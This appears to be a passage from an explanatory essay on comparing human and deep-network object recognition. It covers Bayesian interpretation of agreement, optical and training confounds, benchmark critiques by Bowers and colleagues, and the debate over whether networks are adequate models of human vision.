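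Even a surprising match supports a shared mechanism only against the alternatives considered. Suppose a third hypothesis is that the model learned a different process with the same outward behaviour, and that the strange pattern also has a probability of 0.5 under this hypothesis. If all three hypotheses are equally likely at the start, the match raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 33% to 48%, rather than to the 91% calculated without the third hypothesis. Ruling out the third hypothesis requires evidence from inside the two systems or from new kinds of picture.

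### When people and models disagree

A mismatch can be just as hard to interpret. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does under the conditions of a test. Babies drop toys as if they expected them to float, but they stare longer at an object that hangs in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity but lack control of their hands.

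The eye's optics are an obvious limit of this sort. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas a person sees a screen through an imperfect lens. Firestone notes that some alterations that fool networks are too small to change any value on an ordinary display, so people who "resist" them have never seen them. Elsayed and colleagues made alterations that still fooled networks after the images passed through a model of the retina. When they altered a picture of a cat so that these networks classified it as a dog, the picture acquired dog-like features, and people who saw it briefly also tended to call it a dog.

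Wolff and colleagues found that blurring a CLIP-type model's input made its errors on degraded photographs more human-like. This suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from optical differences in the input. Exposure time has less support as an explanation, since Klein and colleagues found no gain in κ when they showed people the pictures more briefly.

Differences in training are harder to classify as superficial or not, because the answer depends on whether the claim is about an architecture or a particular trained network. Standard networks tend to rely on texture, but Firestone cites studies in which training on restyled, colour-distorted or blurred pictures made them rely more on shape. He takes this as a sign that the networks could always have used shape and that their usual training never required it. This is a good defence of the architecture but a poor one of a particular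 trained network, because the preference for texture is part of how that network now works.

Response options can also create disagreement. Some noise patterns look meaningless to people, but networks label them with high confidence as a crossword puzzle or a bagel. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the networks' labels to choose from, people picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. A sixteen-choice test removes much of this problem by giving people and models the same options. Label mapping remains a problem, because adding probabilities instead of averaging them can change a network's answer.

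A fair comparison of people and models sometimes requires different pictures for each. Ullman and colleagues cropped and shrank photographs until people could barely recognise them. One further small reduction lowered the proportion of people who were correct by 0.71 on average, but the accuracy of computer models by only 0.14. They concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure using the smallest crops that the model BagNet could recognise, and found a drop of 0.99.

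This removes the evidence for a special human process, but 0.71 and 0.99 measure different things. The human figure is a difference between proportions of people, who vary in how much of a picture they need. The BagNet figure is a difference between the probabilities that a single network assigned to the right answer, and networks often assign probabilities close to 0 or 1. The search also stopped where the probability crossed 0.5, which guaranteed some drop. Both Firestone and Funke and colleagues agree that people and BagNet need different details, so the comparison still shows that the two use different information.

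Firestone gives judging whether two shapes are the same as an example of a difference that does seem deep. Kim and colleagues had trained nine convolutional networks on such problems, and all of them stayed near chance. Differences in eyesight or response options couldn't explain this, because people did better than the networks and both had the same two answers to choose from. But Kim's networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues reached high accuracy with a ResNet-50, using 28,000 training pictures instead of a million. With only 1,000 pictures, the network still did worse on same–different problems than on problems about position. People need only a few examples, but they have a lifetime of visual experience, so their faster learning doesn't show that networks need feedback, which Kim and colleagues had suggested.

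Funke and colleagues turned these lessons into five checks. The right-hand column applies them to blurred and noisy photographs.

| Check | Application to degraded pictures |
|---|---|
| Isolate one property | Compare two networks that differ only in, say, whether their training included blur |
| Align the conditions | Match the cropping, resolution and contrast, and state the exposure time |
| Separate necessary from sufficient | If blur training makes errors more human-like, ask whether another change does the same |
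| Test whether the result generalises | Repeat a match found in white noise with other noise and other categories |
| Resist human bias | Do not assume that a network which answers "duck" has used the beak |

Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability. Firestone adds that a small child would probably score badly on Brain-Score's behavioural tests, despite having a human brain.

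Bayes' rule applies to disagreement in the same way. Suppose a low κ has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanisms differ and 0.6 if they are the same, because optics, training and labels can also lower κ. A low κ then reduces belief in a shared mechanism only from 50% to 40%. Aligning the test more carefully makes a low κ much more informative. If better alignment cuts the 0.6 to 0.1, the same low κ reduces belief from 50% to 10%.

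### The dispute over networks as models of vision

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about whether deep networks are good models of human vision. Bowers and colleagues object to the common claim that these networks are the best models available, which rests mainly on how well they classify photographs and predict human errors and brain activity. But good predictions don't require a similar mechanism. Guest and Martin, whom both Bowers and colleagues and Klein and colleagues cite, give the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but has none of its moving parts.

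Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely on controlled experiments, which change one property of the picture to test a hypothesis. They criticise Brain-Score for averaging over such changes, even when the original experiment kept them separate. For example, it averages results across the 17 kinds of picture in the model-vs-human benchmark, which hides whether a model copes with blur but not with noise. They also found that one network ranked in the top ten on one test of the primary visual cortex and outside the top 110 on another.

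The experiments with filtered and noisy pictures make the required controlled changes, but that alone does not make them severe tests. Adding noise makes almost every observer worse, with or without a shared mechanism. To separate the hypotheses, a change must produce a result that would be improbable without a shared mechanism.

Another objection is that benchmarks exclude psychological models that cannot process photographs. One of these is Biederman's recognition-by-components theory, in which people identify objects from simple three-dimensional parts. Bowers and colleagues are right that such theories explain experimental findings that many networks do not. However, a theory must be able to process pictures to predict errors on individual ones, such as which of 100 noisy pictures of ducks people will fail to recognise.

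Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, defend the use of networks on different grounds. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that the core ideas of a research programme often can't be refuted directly and that we should judge a programme by whether it keeps producing new insights. They consider network research highly progressive by this standard. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), replying to Bowers and colleagues in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, make the compatible point that networks are a language in which researchers can express many hypotheses about the brain.

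This defence protects the programme better than it protects any one model. Although a language cannot be false, the claim that people recognise objects as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does is a statement in that language, and it has failed many tests. Researchers may replace each failed network with another and never count the failures against the programme. Lakatos's standard partly guards against this if researchers apply it strictly, because each replacement should then predict something new about people. The noise-trained network of Jang and colleagues comes fairly close to meeting that standard. Without any training on human answers, it predicted better than a standard network did the noise levels at which people recognised individual pictures.

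Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguish networks as statistical tools from networks as computational models, and argue that a model can be good in some respects and poor in others, depending on its purpose. They call networks valuable tools, but only "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. This view fits the evidence on degraded pictures well, since a network can help an experimenter choose noise levels or find informative pictures even if its errors are unlike those of people.

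Other replies concentrated on what to do next. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agreed that networks often use different strategies from people, and argued that the mismatch was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. They proposed better training data and learning algorithms. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) saw the great capacity of networks as an advantage, because it could give psychology a general framework in place of a separate model for each finding. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues replied that they too expected deep networks to play an important role in modelling vision. The remaining dispute was about the purpose of models and how to measure their correspondence with people.

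By 2026 the debate had moved towards what a good model should reproduce. Klein and colleagues argue that it should predict brain activity, and that the same pictures should be easy or hard for it as for people. They compare networks to chess computers, which equal or beat the best human players but play in a measurably different style. Their requirement is reasonable for a model of recognition, as long as the model's agreement with people is judged against how well people agree with each other.

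In a comment on Mayo's 2026 article, Bowers welcomes a Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail, but he remains pessimistic about the field, saying that reviewers and editors still prefer papers that report similarities. He says conferences three times rejected a toolkit for testing networks on classic psychological experiments. He also criticises Centaur, a model that predicted human behaviour better than established cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and colleagues changed the materials in a memory test, Centaur could often recall 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Its accurate predictions in the original experiments had not revealed this difference.

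The rejected papers are one researcher's examples and can't show how common the bias is. The 2020 and 2021 studies of degraded pictures by Geirhos and colleagues are counterexamples, since they reported low agreement between people and networks and were published by the same conference that twice rejected the toolkit. Whether or not reviewers are biased, the Centaur result shows why a model that predicts human answers well should also be tested under conditions designed to make it fail.

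It is less certain how far the negative results extend to newer models. Klein and colleagues are fairly confident that their findings would hold for other networks trained for high accuracy, because their ten networks varied widely in design and training. But all ten came from a benchmark published in 2021. In their blurring experiments, Wolff and colleagues also found that changing only the input can considerably raise an existing model's measured agreement. A low κ for older networks with unfiltered input is therefore weak evidence about the multimodal models of 2026.
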